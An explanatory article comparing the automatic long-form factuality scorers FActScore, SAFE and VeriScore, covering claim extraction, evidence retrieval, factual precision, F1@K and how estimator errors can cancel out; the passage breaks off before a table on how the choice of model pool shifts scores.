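# FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore: how automatic scorers of long-form factuality work and how they compare

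## What does a long-form factuality score measure?

A long-form factuality score estimates how much of a long text written by a language model agrees with outside evidence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer in several paragraphs, and a request like "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England" has no answer key that a program could check the reply against. Automatic scorers instead break the text into short statements, called claims, look up evidence on each one and count how many the evidence supports. Developers use the scores to rank models and sometimes to train them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to reproduce training methods, several of which reward a model for producing claims that evidence supports.

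Later work often returns to three of these scorers. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed FActScore, which rates biographies by the percentage of their claims that Wikipedia supports. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE adapts FActScore's claim extraction to other topics and checks the claims with Google Search. *VERISCORE* proposed VeriScore, which also uses Google Search but extracts only claims that outside sources could confirm or refute. The paper criticizes both earlier scorers. SAFE is a competitor's work, but Mohit Iyyer also co-wrote *FACTSCORE*, so the criticism of FActScore comes partly from one of its own authors.

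### Why one label is not enough

A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show how much of the answer is supported. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two short texts, one with 66.7% of its claims supported and the other with 10.0%. A scorer that requires every claim to be supported gives both texts zero.

An all-or-nothing label depends on how long an answer is as well as on how accurate it is. ChatGPT's biographies in that study contained about 35 claims each. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right, and errors were independent, a biography of that length would contain no errors about 17% of the time. At 99% per claim, the figure would be about 70%. These estimates are rough because real errors cluster.

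Judging sentence by sentence has much the same problem, because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported information. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of them mixed the two kinds. One sentence in the data, about the performer Ylona Garcia, names three television programmes and breaks into eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of the claims, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but does not support her appearances in the other two programmes. The annotators marked the last two claims as irrelevant, because whether a programme is a television show hardly matters if she was not in it. Some earlier researchers had used a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues avoid it because its definition may be subjective and lead annotators to disagree.

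Those figures describe models from 2023. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, from August 2025, five models had error rates between 1.0% and 5.7% on FActScore's prompts. The two sets of figures are only loosely comparable, because the newer models could browse the web and the ChatGPT of 2023 could not. Models also still mix faithful and fabricated claims in one response. *IUQ* (2026) reports that this is more likely on FActScore's prompts, which mainly concern lesser-known people, than on a prompt set about popular topics.

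Counting errors by claim can rank two models in the opposite order from counting them by response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* (August 2025) reports that o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and GPT-4o 12.9%, but that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Both gaps are small, and the second count covers only major errors, but the two rates measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an update to ChatGPT, also gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one, as judged by a grading model with web access. On the report's three sets of difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's.

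The case for scoring individual claims is weaker when the point of a sentence lies in how its parts connect. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence could confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one solidified the other. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) also object, in *ElementCheck*, that automatic splitting adds noise because it sometimes cuts too finely or shifts the meaning. Their system checks structurally simple sentences whole and splits only the complex ones. They compared it with other scorers on five backbone models (the language models that do a scorer's extracting and judging), and it had the best average score across the five. This is a good reason to doubt that the finest split is always the best one,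 but it doesn't support giving a whole answer a single label.

### The shared pipeline

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all work through the same four stages in the same order. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists the first three, and the fourth turns the verdicts into a number.

1. Claim extraction: a language model reads the text and lists the claims in it. A claim such as "She won it twice" is useless as a search query, so a scorer that searches the web also needs decontextualization, which means rewriting the claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance with a name in place of "she".
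2. Evidence retrieval: for each claim, the scorer fetches passages from a knowledge source, the body of text against which it checks. This may be one Wikipedia article or the whole web.
3. Verification: a language model reads the claim next to its passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. Aggregation: the scorer combines the labels into a score for the response, then averages over many responses to get a score for the model that wrote them.

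*EAVer* (2026), which proposes a less rigid procedure, points out that all three scorers verify each claim independently of the others. This makes it easier to see why a score is low, since each claim is listed with its label. However, errors in one step carry over to the next. If the extraction step garbles a claim, the search looks for evidence on the garbled version, and the verifier then gives a reasonable verdict on something the text never stated.

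### Factual precision, worked through once

The simplest way to combine the labels is factual precision, the share of a response's extracted claims that are supported:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ extracted claims

Elin Marsh is an imaginary botanist. Asked "Who was Elin Marsh?", a model answers: "Elin Marsh was a Welsh botanist, born in Cardiff in 1902. She studied at Leeds, described eleven species of moss, won the Harcourt Medal and published a memoir. Mosses are plants without flowers. They reproduce by spores." The knowledge source, an encyclopedia, correctly gives her year of birth as 1904 and mentions neither a medal nor a memoir. Marsh did write a memoir, but she never won the medal.

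| Claim | True | Supported by the encyclopedia | Relevant to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elin Marsh was Welsh. | yes | yes | yes |
| Elin Marsh was a botanist. | yes | yes | yes |
| Elin Marsh was born in Cardiff. | yes | yes | yes |
| Elin Marsh was born in 1902. | no | no | yes |
| Elin Marsh studied at Leeds. | yes | yes | yes |
| Elin Marsh described eleven species of moss. | yes | yes | yes |
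| Elin Marsh won the Harcourt Medal. | no | no | yes |
| Elin Marsh published a memoir. | yes | no | yes |
| Mosses are plants without flowers. | yes | yes | no |
| Mosses reproduce by spores. | yes | yes | no |

Seven of the ten claims are supported, so factual precision is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, although eight are true. If the scorer searched the web instead and found a bookseller's page for the memoir, the same answer would score 0.8. The score also depends on how the scorer treats irrelevant claims. Excluding the two claims about mosses would give 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, while keeping them in the total without giving them credit would give 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.

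Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The reply "Elin Marsh was a botanist" would score a perfect 1.0. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong year of birth lowers the score as much as an invented medal.

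### True, supported and relevant

A claim is true if it describes things as they are, supported if a particular source backs it, and relevant if it helps answer the prompt. Factual precision measures support, which Min and colleagues chose because sources conflict and, in their view, the truth of a statement should depend on a source that the score's users trust.

A claim can be marked unsupported and still be true. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about her fight against female genital mutilation in Britain. The claim was marked unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention the book, although Google Books lists it. Min and colleagues found this case when they rechecked 30 unsupported claims about little-known people against the whole web. They found support for three of the 30. The sample is small, and Wikipedia's coverage is likely to be thinnest for little-known people,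 so the 10% rate may not apply to other subjects.

The word "unsupported" covers two situations: the evidence contradicts the claim, or the evidence does not settle it. VeriScore originally labeled these separately but merged them because contradiction was so rare. When its annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. *DeepFact* (2026), which reran several scorers, lists the labels supported, inconclusive and contradictory, then also merges the last two. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found a similar pattern and concluded that factual errors arise more often from a lack of evidence than from contradiction. But "errors" is too strong a word for claims that only lack evidence. Some of them are surely fabrications, but others are like the Wardere memoir example, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

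A false claim can also be supported when the source is wrong. Wikipedia stated in one place that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director, but a table there correctly showed only one. If a scorer retrieved only the first passage, it would be reasonable to mark the false claim as supported.

A claim can be supported and still be irrelevant to the prompt. Asked for a biography of John Estes, one model described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. A search would readily support such claims, but they are useless to someone who asked about John. Human annotators working for Min and colleagues could mark them irrelevant. Automatic scorers are less dependable at catching them. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that had no information on a garden designer called Diego Suarez and instead explained that garden designers consider the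 climate and the soil. VeriScore counted these statements as supported. They are examples of filler claims, which are supported but do not help to answer the prompt. Removing the irrelevant ones lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers. Amatya and colleagues also say that all three scorers ignore relevance, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of SAFE as having a relevance check.

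### Where the three scorers differ

The three scorers share the same stages but carry them out differently, beginning with what counts as a claim. FActScore breaks everything in the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which reran all three scorers on a single backbone model, describes SAFE as a four-step process that includes making each claim self-contained. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE inherits FActScore's practice of extracting everything. VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. This choice affects the score. If an answer compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, a scorer that treats the comparison as a claim will probably find no support for it and mark the answer down.

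The scorers also search different sources for evidence. FActScore's automatic version searches only the Wikipedia article on the person in question. Song and colleagues report that SAFE uses Google Search, and VeriScore does too, using the search snippets, the few lines of each page shown in the results. A wider search will find Wardere's memoir, but it may also return pages that are wrong or about someone else with the same name.

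The last choice is how to combine the verdicts. FActScore averages factual precision over the responses in which a model did not decline to answer. VeriScore uses F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE. This formula also penalizes an answer for containing too few supported claims. However, the formula can differ between papers that use the same scorer name. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes a version of VeriScore that gives each claim a value between 0 and 1 and takes the mean, which does not penalize an answer for being short.

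## How does FActScore work, and how accurate is its automatic version?

FActScore is the average factual precision of a model's answers, excluding prompts the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues first paid people to calculate it for three models, then built a program, the estimator, to approximate the human result. Both versions are called FActScore, but nearly every score published since comes from a program.

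### The definition and its assumptions

Let f(y) be the factual precision of a response y, with atomic facts as the claims. The score of a language model M is:

FActScore(M) = the mean of f(y) over all prompts to which M responds

Each response counts equally, whatever its length. If the source supports 5 of 10 facts in one of a model's biographies and 45 of 50 in another, the model's score is the mean of 50% and 90%, or 70%, although the source supports 83% of all 60 facts.

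The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy the first and third assumptions fairly well. Biographies mostly consist of specific, objective statements and allow tests on people of many nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and is mostly consistent.

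The FActScore paper follows earlier work in weighting all facts equally and gives no argument for doing so. This is a strong assumption, because a statement counts for more when the extraction step splits it into more facts. One example in the extraction prompt includes a clause saying that NASA selected the astronaut Michael Collins in its third group in 1963. The clause is split into five overlapping facts, starting with "Collins became an astronaut" and adding a detail each time.

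### The human study

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and spread the sample over five levels of fame and four world regions. They asked for a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT then broke the biographies into atomic facts. Human annotators corrected its list, splitting 18% of the facts and merging 34%.

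A separate group of freelance fact-checkers labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They could consult any page of English Wikipedia but no other source. The work cost about $4 per biography.

| System | Atomic facts per response | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
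| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

The score excludes abstentions but keeps irrelevant facts in the total, which lowers it. For ChatGPT, 50.0 ÷ 85.8 gives 58.3%. Without the irrelevant facts, ChatGPT would score about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%, so these facts account for half of PerplexityAI's shortfall from 100%. PerplexityAI often copied search results about something else.

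Its remaining errors are of several kinds. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the facts marked unsupported, of which 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Checking another seven required reading the whole page, usually because it omitted something it would have included if true. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for biographies of the best-known people to 16% for those of the most obscure. All three systems did worse on facts that came later in a biography.

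Two annotators labeled the same facts in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements arose because support was debatable, which violates the first assumption. For example, Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to its text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented one. In a few other cases, Wikipedia was inconsistent, giving both 2008 and 2009 as the start of Tim Fischer's term as an ambassador. Such cases are uncommon in biographies, but they limit how precisely anyone can measure an estimator against human labels.

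The three scores are now out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed error rates on FActScore's prompts, without web search, of 2.8% for GPT-5, 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini. These figures come from a different method, in which o3 listed the claims relevant to each prompt and checked them by browsing the web, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) also reports an error rate on 500 of the biography prompts, for a model with search tools. The technology news site VentureBeat gives the figure as 2.97%, down from 9.89% for the earlier version. A recent result labeled "FActScore" may therefore share little with the 2023 method except the prompts.

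### The automatic estimator

The estimator replaces the annotators with language models and a search over Wikipedia. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, describe the original code in detail before adapting it to openly available models. It works in this order:

1. The program cuts the biography into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT, along with examples of sentences and the atomic facts they contain. A keyword search picks examples that resemble the sentence.
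2. For each atomic fact, a retrieval system takes the fact and the person's name and finds the five most relevant passages. It searches only that person's article, in a copy of Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A language model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" If the program can see the model's probabilities, it compares those of the two answers. Otherwise it looks for "True" or "False" in the reply.
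4. An optional nonparametric check hides each token of the fact in turn. A second model, which fills gaps by looking up matching phrases in a body of text, estimates how likely the hidden token is. If the average falls below a threshold, the check rejects the fact. The estimator then counts a fact as supported only if it passes both this check and the True/False question.

Min and colleagues tried both ChatGPT and a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions in the third step. The optional nonparametric check mainly helps LLaMA, whose answers are more easily skewed by associations from its training. Given the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, LLaMA answered "True" even with passages from his article, probably because of his name. The nonparametric check used a passage that calls him Canadian and rejected the statement.

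FActScore also tested turning each fact into a question and comparing answers, a common method in research on summaries. This did worse because the questions were often vague. For the fact that Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job and got the answer "Vice President". That was also correct, but it did not match "architect", so the method marked the fact unsupported.

### Where the "below 2%" figure comes from

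The abstract of *FACTSCORE* reports an error rate of less than 2% for its automatic estimator. This error rate is the gap between the human score and the estimated score for a whole model, not the share of individual verdicts that are wrong. For example, if people give a model 58.3% and the estimator gives it 58.7%, the error rate is 0.4 points.

The table shows this gap in percentage points for each variant and each of the three systems. "Passages" means the language model saw the retrieved text, and "check" means the nonparametric check.

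| Variant | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Check alone | 14.8 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA, no passages | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| LLaMA + passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA + passages + check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT + passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT + passages + check | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

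No variant has an error below 2 points on all three systems, and each is off by at least 6.8 points on at least one of them. The advertised figure uses the best variant for each system: LLaMA with the check for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a variant without the check for PerplexityAI. Choosing the best variant requires human scores, which someone evaluating a new model does not have.

Random verdicts give every model a score of about 50%, which happens to be close to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. On those two systems, random verdicts come closer to the human scores than LLaMA with passages does. A small error rate is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can tell supported facts from unsupported ones.

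Min and colleagues also tested whether the estimates rank the three systems correctly. Both variants they recommend, ChatGPT with passages and LLaMA with passages and the check, do so. But the LLaMA variant gives ChatGPT 58.7% and PerplexityAI 61.6%, which shrinks the gap between them from 13.2 points to 2.9.

They then ran both on 6,500 biographies from twelve models and from human writers, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, so they rise and fall together, but they can still differ in level. On the page for their software package, Min and colleagues list GPT-4 at 73.1% with the ChatGPT variant, slightly ahead of ChatGPT, and at 59.9% with the LLaMA variant, slightly behind it. Lage and Ostermann, using open models throughout, gave GPT-4 only 50.1%, though their scores also correlate with both sets at over 0.99. A FActScore is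 thus hard to interpret unless its author names the variant, and comparing scores from different variants is a mistake.

### How wrong verdicts cancel out

An estimator can get a model's score exactly right while misjudging many individual facts. Suppose a set of biographies contains 100 atomic facts, of which Wikipedia supports 70. The estimator wrongly accepts 15 of the 30 unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 15 of the 70 supported ones. It counts 55 + 15 = 70 facts as supported, so its score is 70% and its error rate is zero. Yet 30 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, and half of the facts it flags as unsupported are actually supported.

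The appendix to *FACTSCORE* deals with this by also measuring individual verdicts. It uses an F1 score for finding unsupported facts, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged facts that are unsupported and the share of unsupported facts that the estimator flags. In the example above, both shares are 15 ÷ 30, so F1 is 50%.

One of the real results is very close to that example. On PerplexityAI's biographies, LLaMA with passages had an error rate of 0.1 points and an F1 of 51.1%. Together, these figures imply that out of every 100 facts, it wrongly accepted about 14 and wrongly rejected about 14. This estimate is rough, because F1 pools all the facts and uses the list that humans had corrected, but it suggests that the score in the table is nearly perfect largely because the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

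On ChatGPT's biographies, the two measures rank the estimators differently. LLaMA with passages and the check missed the human score by only 0.4 points, while ChatGPT with passages missed it by 6.8. But the ChatGPT variant did better on individual facts, with an F1 of 80.2% compared with 70.5% for the LLaMA variant. By the same rough arithmetic, it got about 15 verdicts in 100 wrong, compared with about 24 for the LLaMA variant. Most of the ChatGPT variant's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which inflates the score.

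Even the best variant, ChatGPT with passages, scored much lower on PerplexityAI's biographies, with an F1 of 65.8% compared with 87.5% on InstructGPT's. Part of the drop occurs because F1 depends on how common unsupported facts are. They are rarer in PerplexityAI's biographies and so harder to flag without false alarms. Flagging every fact would give an F1 of 30.9% on PerplexityAI's biographies and 71.4% on InstructGPT's.

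Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from this variant and traced 70% to passages that contained no direct evidence either way. For instance, a checker may have to read the whole article to establish that an actor did not appear in a film. In another 17% of cases, the right passage was there but the other passages led the model to the wrong verdict. The model simply misjudged the right passage in only one case, so a stronger language model alone would not have fixed most of these errors.

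Cancellation would be less of a worry if it were stable from one model to the next. It isn't, as a little algebra shows. Let p be the true factual precision, a the share of unsupported facts that the estimator wrongly accepts, and r the share of supported facts that it wrongly rejects. Then:

estimated score − p = (1 − p) × a − p × r

In the example, a is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 and r is 15 ÷ 70 = 0.21, and the two terms are equal when p is 0.7. An estimator with these error rates would report about 76% for a model whose true precision was 90%, and about 61% for a model at 40%. The 50-point gap between the models would shrink to about 14 points. Their order would stay the same, which helps explain why estimators can rank models well and still get their scores wrong. The formula also implies that wrongly rejected facts matter more as models improve, because a very accurate model produces few unsupported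 facts that the estimator could accept by mistake.

In practice, a and r also change with the material. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. FActScore's estimator was not among the five, but its True/False step does the same task. On one set of dialogue summaries, two checkers had the same accuracy on single claims, averaged over supported and unsupported ones. Yet GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while the other checker, a small open model, overstated it by 11.2. Across datasets, the direction of the error was unpredictable. Rankings were more reliable. Where human labels showed one system to be significantly better than another, no checker showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Godbole and Jia advise checking a sample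 by hand before relying on a checker for new material, which applies equally to FActScore.

### What the authors warned about

Min and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that the estimator is "not perfect in individual judgments" and that the best variant depends on the text. They also advised against using FActScore where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, or where the sources often conflict. This advice follows from the method's assumptions and applies to many of the questions people ask chatbots.

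Their other main warning is that FActScore, like any measure of precision alone, does not penalize a model for writing less or for declining the hard prompts. In the human study, ChatGPT led InstructGPT by 15.8 points, but it declined 14.2% of the prompts. Counting refusals as zero would cut the lead to 7.7 points. The score also doesn't reflect length. With the ChatGPT variant, the open models Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B scored 46.6% and 47.7%, but a Vicuna biography contained about 51 atomic facts and an Alpaca biography about 17. By that estimate, a Vicuna biography had roughly 24 supported facts and 27 unsupported ones, and an Alpaca biography had 8 and 9. Vicuna also declined almost a quarter of the prompts, while Alpaca answered them all. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score.

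The software's default settings differ from the definition in two ways. First, the package from Min and colleagues lowers the score of any response with fewer than 10 atomic facts, a penalty that is not in the formula. It also returns the unpenalized score, and users can switch the penalty off. Second, automatic detection of abstentions is off. Unless users turn it on or blank out the refusals themselves, the program scores a response like "I could not find any information about this person" as if it were a biography.

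## How does SAFE work, and how does it count recall?

FActScore's formula measures only precision, and its software adds a length penalty. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues, uses F1@K, which includes the amount of information in the score itself. F1@K doesn't depend on the pipeline that extracts and checks the claims.

### One claim, step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compare the scorers on a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Suppose the biography mentions *The Devil's Advocate* and then names Taylor Hackford as the film's director. SAFE would handle this as follows:

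1. Extraction: a language model splits the sentence into claims, including "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford." According to Song and colleagues, the prompt is FActScore's with a brief task description in front, so it is still geared to biographies.
2. Revision: the model makes the claim self-contained by rewriting it as "*The Devil's Advocate* was directed by Taylor Hackford."
3. Relevance check: the model decides whether the claim is worth checking, given the question. A film's director is a marginal detail in an actor's biography, so this claim could go either way. If the model judges it irrelevant, SAFE drops it.
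4. Search: the model writes a Google query, collects the results and writes another query. By default it does this five times for each claim.
5. Verdict: the model compares the claim with the results and decides whether they support it.

SAFE labels each claim as supported, irrelevant or unsupported, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Its many model calls make it slow and expensive.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses a similar pipeline that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. The model writes each new query using its earlier queries and the passages they returned, so it can look for evidence it doesn't yet have. The verdict prompt tells the model to accept a claim if the evidence strongly implies it, even if no passage states it directly.

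Repeating the search may add less than expected. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's search results and argue that the extra text can distract the model. Their scorer makes one query per claim and agreed with human judges more often than SAFE did. But it also checks Wikipedia first, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra queries do harm.

SAFE needs the revision step because it searches the web. FActScore can leave a claim such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*" unrevised, because it checks the claim against Flaherty's article and "his" can only mean Flaherty.

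However, while a fixed article identifies who "he" refers to, it doesn't identify which film "the film" refers to when an actor has appeared in many. Revision also lets a scorer use evidence from elsewhere. Flaherty's Wikipedia article doesn't support the claim about Hackford, but the film's own article does, and a scorer can find that article only if the claim names the film.

Even a full name may not be enough to identify someone. Song and colleagues had three annotators check whether Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, and each reached a different verdict, probably because the search results covered more than one person with that name.

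### The relevance check

According to Song and colleagues, Wei and colleagues justified the relevance check with the example of a model that answers a question about the Eiffel Tower by saying that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues never saw such an answer in their experiments. Zhao and colleagues, who generated their texts with GPT-4o, saw no completely irrelevant statements either.

Song and colleagues tested the check by running SAFE's extraction steps on five texts. The check removed 11% of the 211 claims (about 24), but 58% of the removed claims (about 14) were actually relevant. The other ten were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all. So in this test the check didn't catch any claims like the Nile one, which it was meant to remove.

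The sample is small, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. In the example Song and colleagues print, someone asked what castles looked like inside at their peak and whether a few were especially beautiful. A human answer recommended Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE dropped the claim that the castle was built from 1232 to 1239. Song and colleagues count this as a mistake because the castle is part of the answer. But the question wasn't about construction dates, and another judge might also have found the claim irrelevant.

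The check may matter less on the prompts that Wei and colleagues designed SAFE for. When Amatya and colleagues reran SAFE on 190 of these prompts, responses from a small Llama 3 model averaged 46.0 claims, of which 30.5 were supported and 14.7 unsupported. The remaining 0.8 claims per response were presumably irrelevant. The reported precision of 67.5% also matches a total that excludes irrelevant claims, whereas FActScore's total includes them.

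SAFE's relevance check may be poor, but scorers still have reason to include one. In a separate experiment, Amatya and colleagues tested several versions of another small Llama model. For each version that gave long answers, they found filler claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies.

### The LongFact prompts

Wei and colleagues also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for answers of several paragraphs. According to *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and each is about a specific concept or object within one of 38 topics. Later papers often use a subset of 250 prompts about objects.

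Huang and Chen followed the same procedure to generate new prompts. They instructed the model writing the prompts to ask a general question about something specific and niche, such as a person, place, event or company, without focusing on a particular aspect, such as its history or significance. Researchers then usually add a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible", so the prompts call for everything a model knows about the topic.

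LongFact is less varied than its 38 topics suggest. Song and colleagues note that in six of them, including mathematics and medicine, most of the object prompts are "Who is" questions, which are in effect requests for biographies. They add that Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels only on biographies.

Scores also depend heavily on the exact prompts. When Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, scores for the same model shifted by about 19 points. LongFact scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

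### From precision and recall to F1@K

Recall normally means the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Calculating it requires a complete list of those facts, and no such list exists for an open-ended question. SAFE replaces the list with a target number, K. If a response has T extracted claims, of which S are supported, then:

precision = S ÷ T

recall = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

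If no claims are supported, F1@K is 0. Otherwise, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a single correct claim no longer earns a high score.

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler version:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K) when S is at most K

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + S) when S is at least K

The choice of K can change which of two responses scores higher. Suppose response A has 30 claims, 24 of them supported, and response B has 10, all supported.

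| | Precision | Recall at K = 32 | F1@32 | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Response B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B scores higher at K = 10, and A scores clearly higher at K = 32. The order changes between K = 12, where B leads by 0.91 to 0.89, and K = 13, where B drops to 0.87 and A stays at 0.89.

A model's overall score is the mean of F1@K over its responses. This generally differs from the F1@K calculated from the model's average precision and average recall.

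### Setting K

One way to choose K is by how much information readers want. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines K as the number of facts a user desires, and Huang and Chen interpret it similarly, using 100 on LongFact. A fixed K has the advantage of staying the same when new models appear, but it is a guess unless someone has asked readers how many facts they want.

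The recall formula printed in Huang and Chen's paper counts all of a response's claims, including unsupported ones, and divides by K, which would let a model raise its recall by making things up. The paper's results better fit the usual formula, which counts only supported claims. It reports an F1@100 of 61.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 52.4 claims at 89.25% precision. Those averages give an F1@100 of about 61 with the usual formula and 66 with the printed one.

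Song and colleagues instead set K separately for each kind of prompt, using the median number of claims extracted from 16 models' responses. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 11 for a set of real ChatGPT conversations and 4 for FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. The method adapts K to the task without guesswork. However, the median reflects how much models write, which may be more or less than readers need. It also means that about half of all responses have too few claims to reach full recall, even if every claim is supported.

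Some researchers take their value of K from other work. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 32, the same as Song and colleagues' median for LongFact. But the HalluLens prompts come from sections of Wikipedia articles and are often narrower than LongFact's. One asks for a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion, and a good answer may not need 32 supported claims.

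### Does F1@K reward length?

F1@K rewards adding claims, up to a point. While a response has fewer than K supported claims, adding another raises its expected score if the new claim's chance of being supported is greater than S ÷ (T + K), which is half the current F1@K. At K = 32, this threshold is 24 ÷ 62, or 39%, for response A and 24% for response B. A model can therefore raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported. Once the response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is greater than the response's current precision.

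The effect is easy to see in Huang and Chen's results at K = 100:

| Model | Claims per response | Precision | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 89.3% | 61.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 131.6 | 66.8% | 75.4 |

OLMo, a small open model, scores almost 14 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its average response contained about 44 unsupported claims, compared with about 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many readers would prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo's shorter answers.

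Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs. In their study, a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.5 and an older one 56.0, which they attribute to the newer version's shorter responses. On FreshQA, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o, although 72.7% of its claims were supported, compared with 74.7% of GPT-4o's. Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per response, above the K of 4, while GPT-4o averaged 3.4. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o tended to keep to the point, while Haiku tended to add background information.

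Longer answers also tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well. Because the drop is only four points, F1@K would generally favor the longer biography if K were well above the number of claims in the shorter one.

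Whether this is a flaw depends on the prompt. The usual LongFact prompt asks for as many details as possible, so a response with ten claims has not followed the instructions and deserves a lower score. This reasoning doesn't apply to FreshQA, where a short answer is often all the user needs. Song and colleagues suggest making all models write answers of similar length, but note that people don't use chatbots that way and that forcing a model to write more can produce more errors.

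Models with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in precision. In Bang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were almost tied, with F1@32 scores of 58.5. Haiku's precision was 65.2% and Sonnet's was 57.0%, but Sonnet offset its lower precision by giving more supported claims.

### What happens when the pool changes

If K is the median for a pool of models, a model's score depends on the other models in the pool. Amatya and colleagues measured this by rescoring the same responses with the K values from five different pools. The table shows a small Llama model's scores on biographies before and after it was trained to be more factual.

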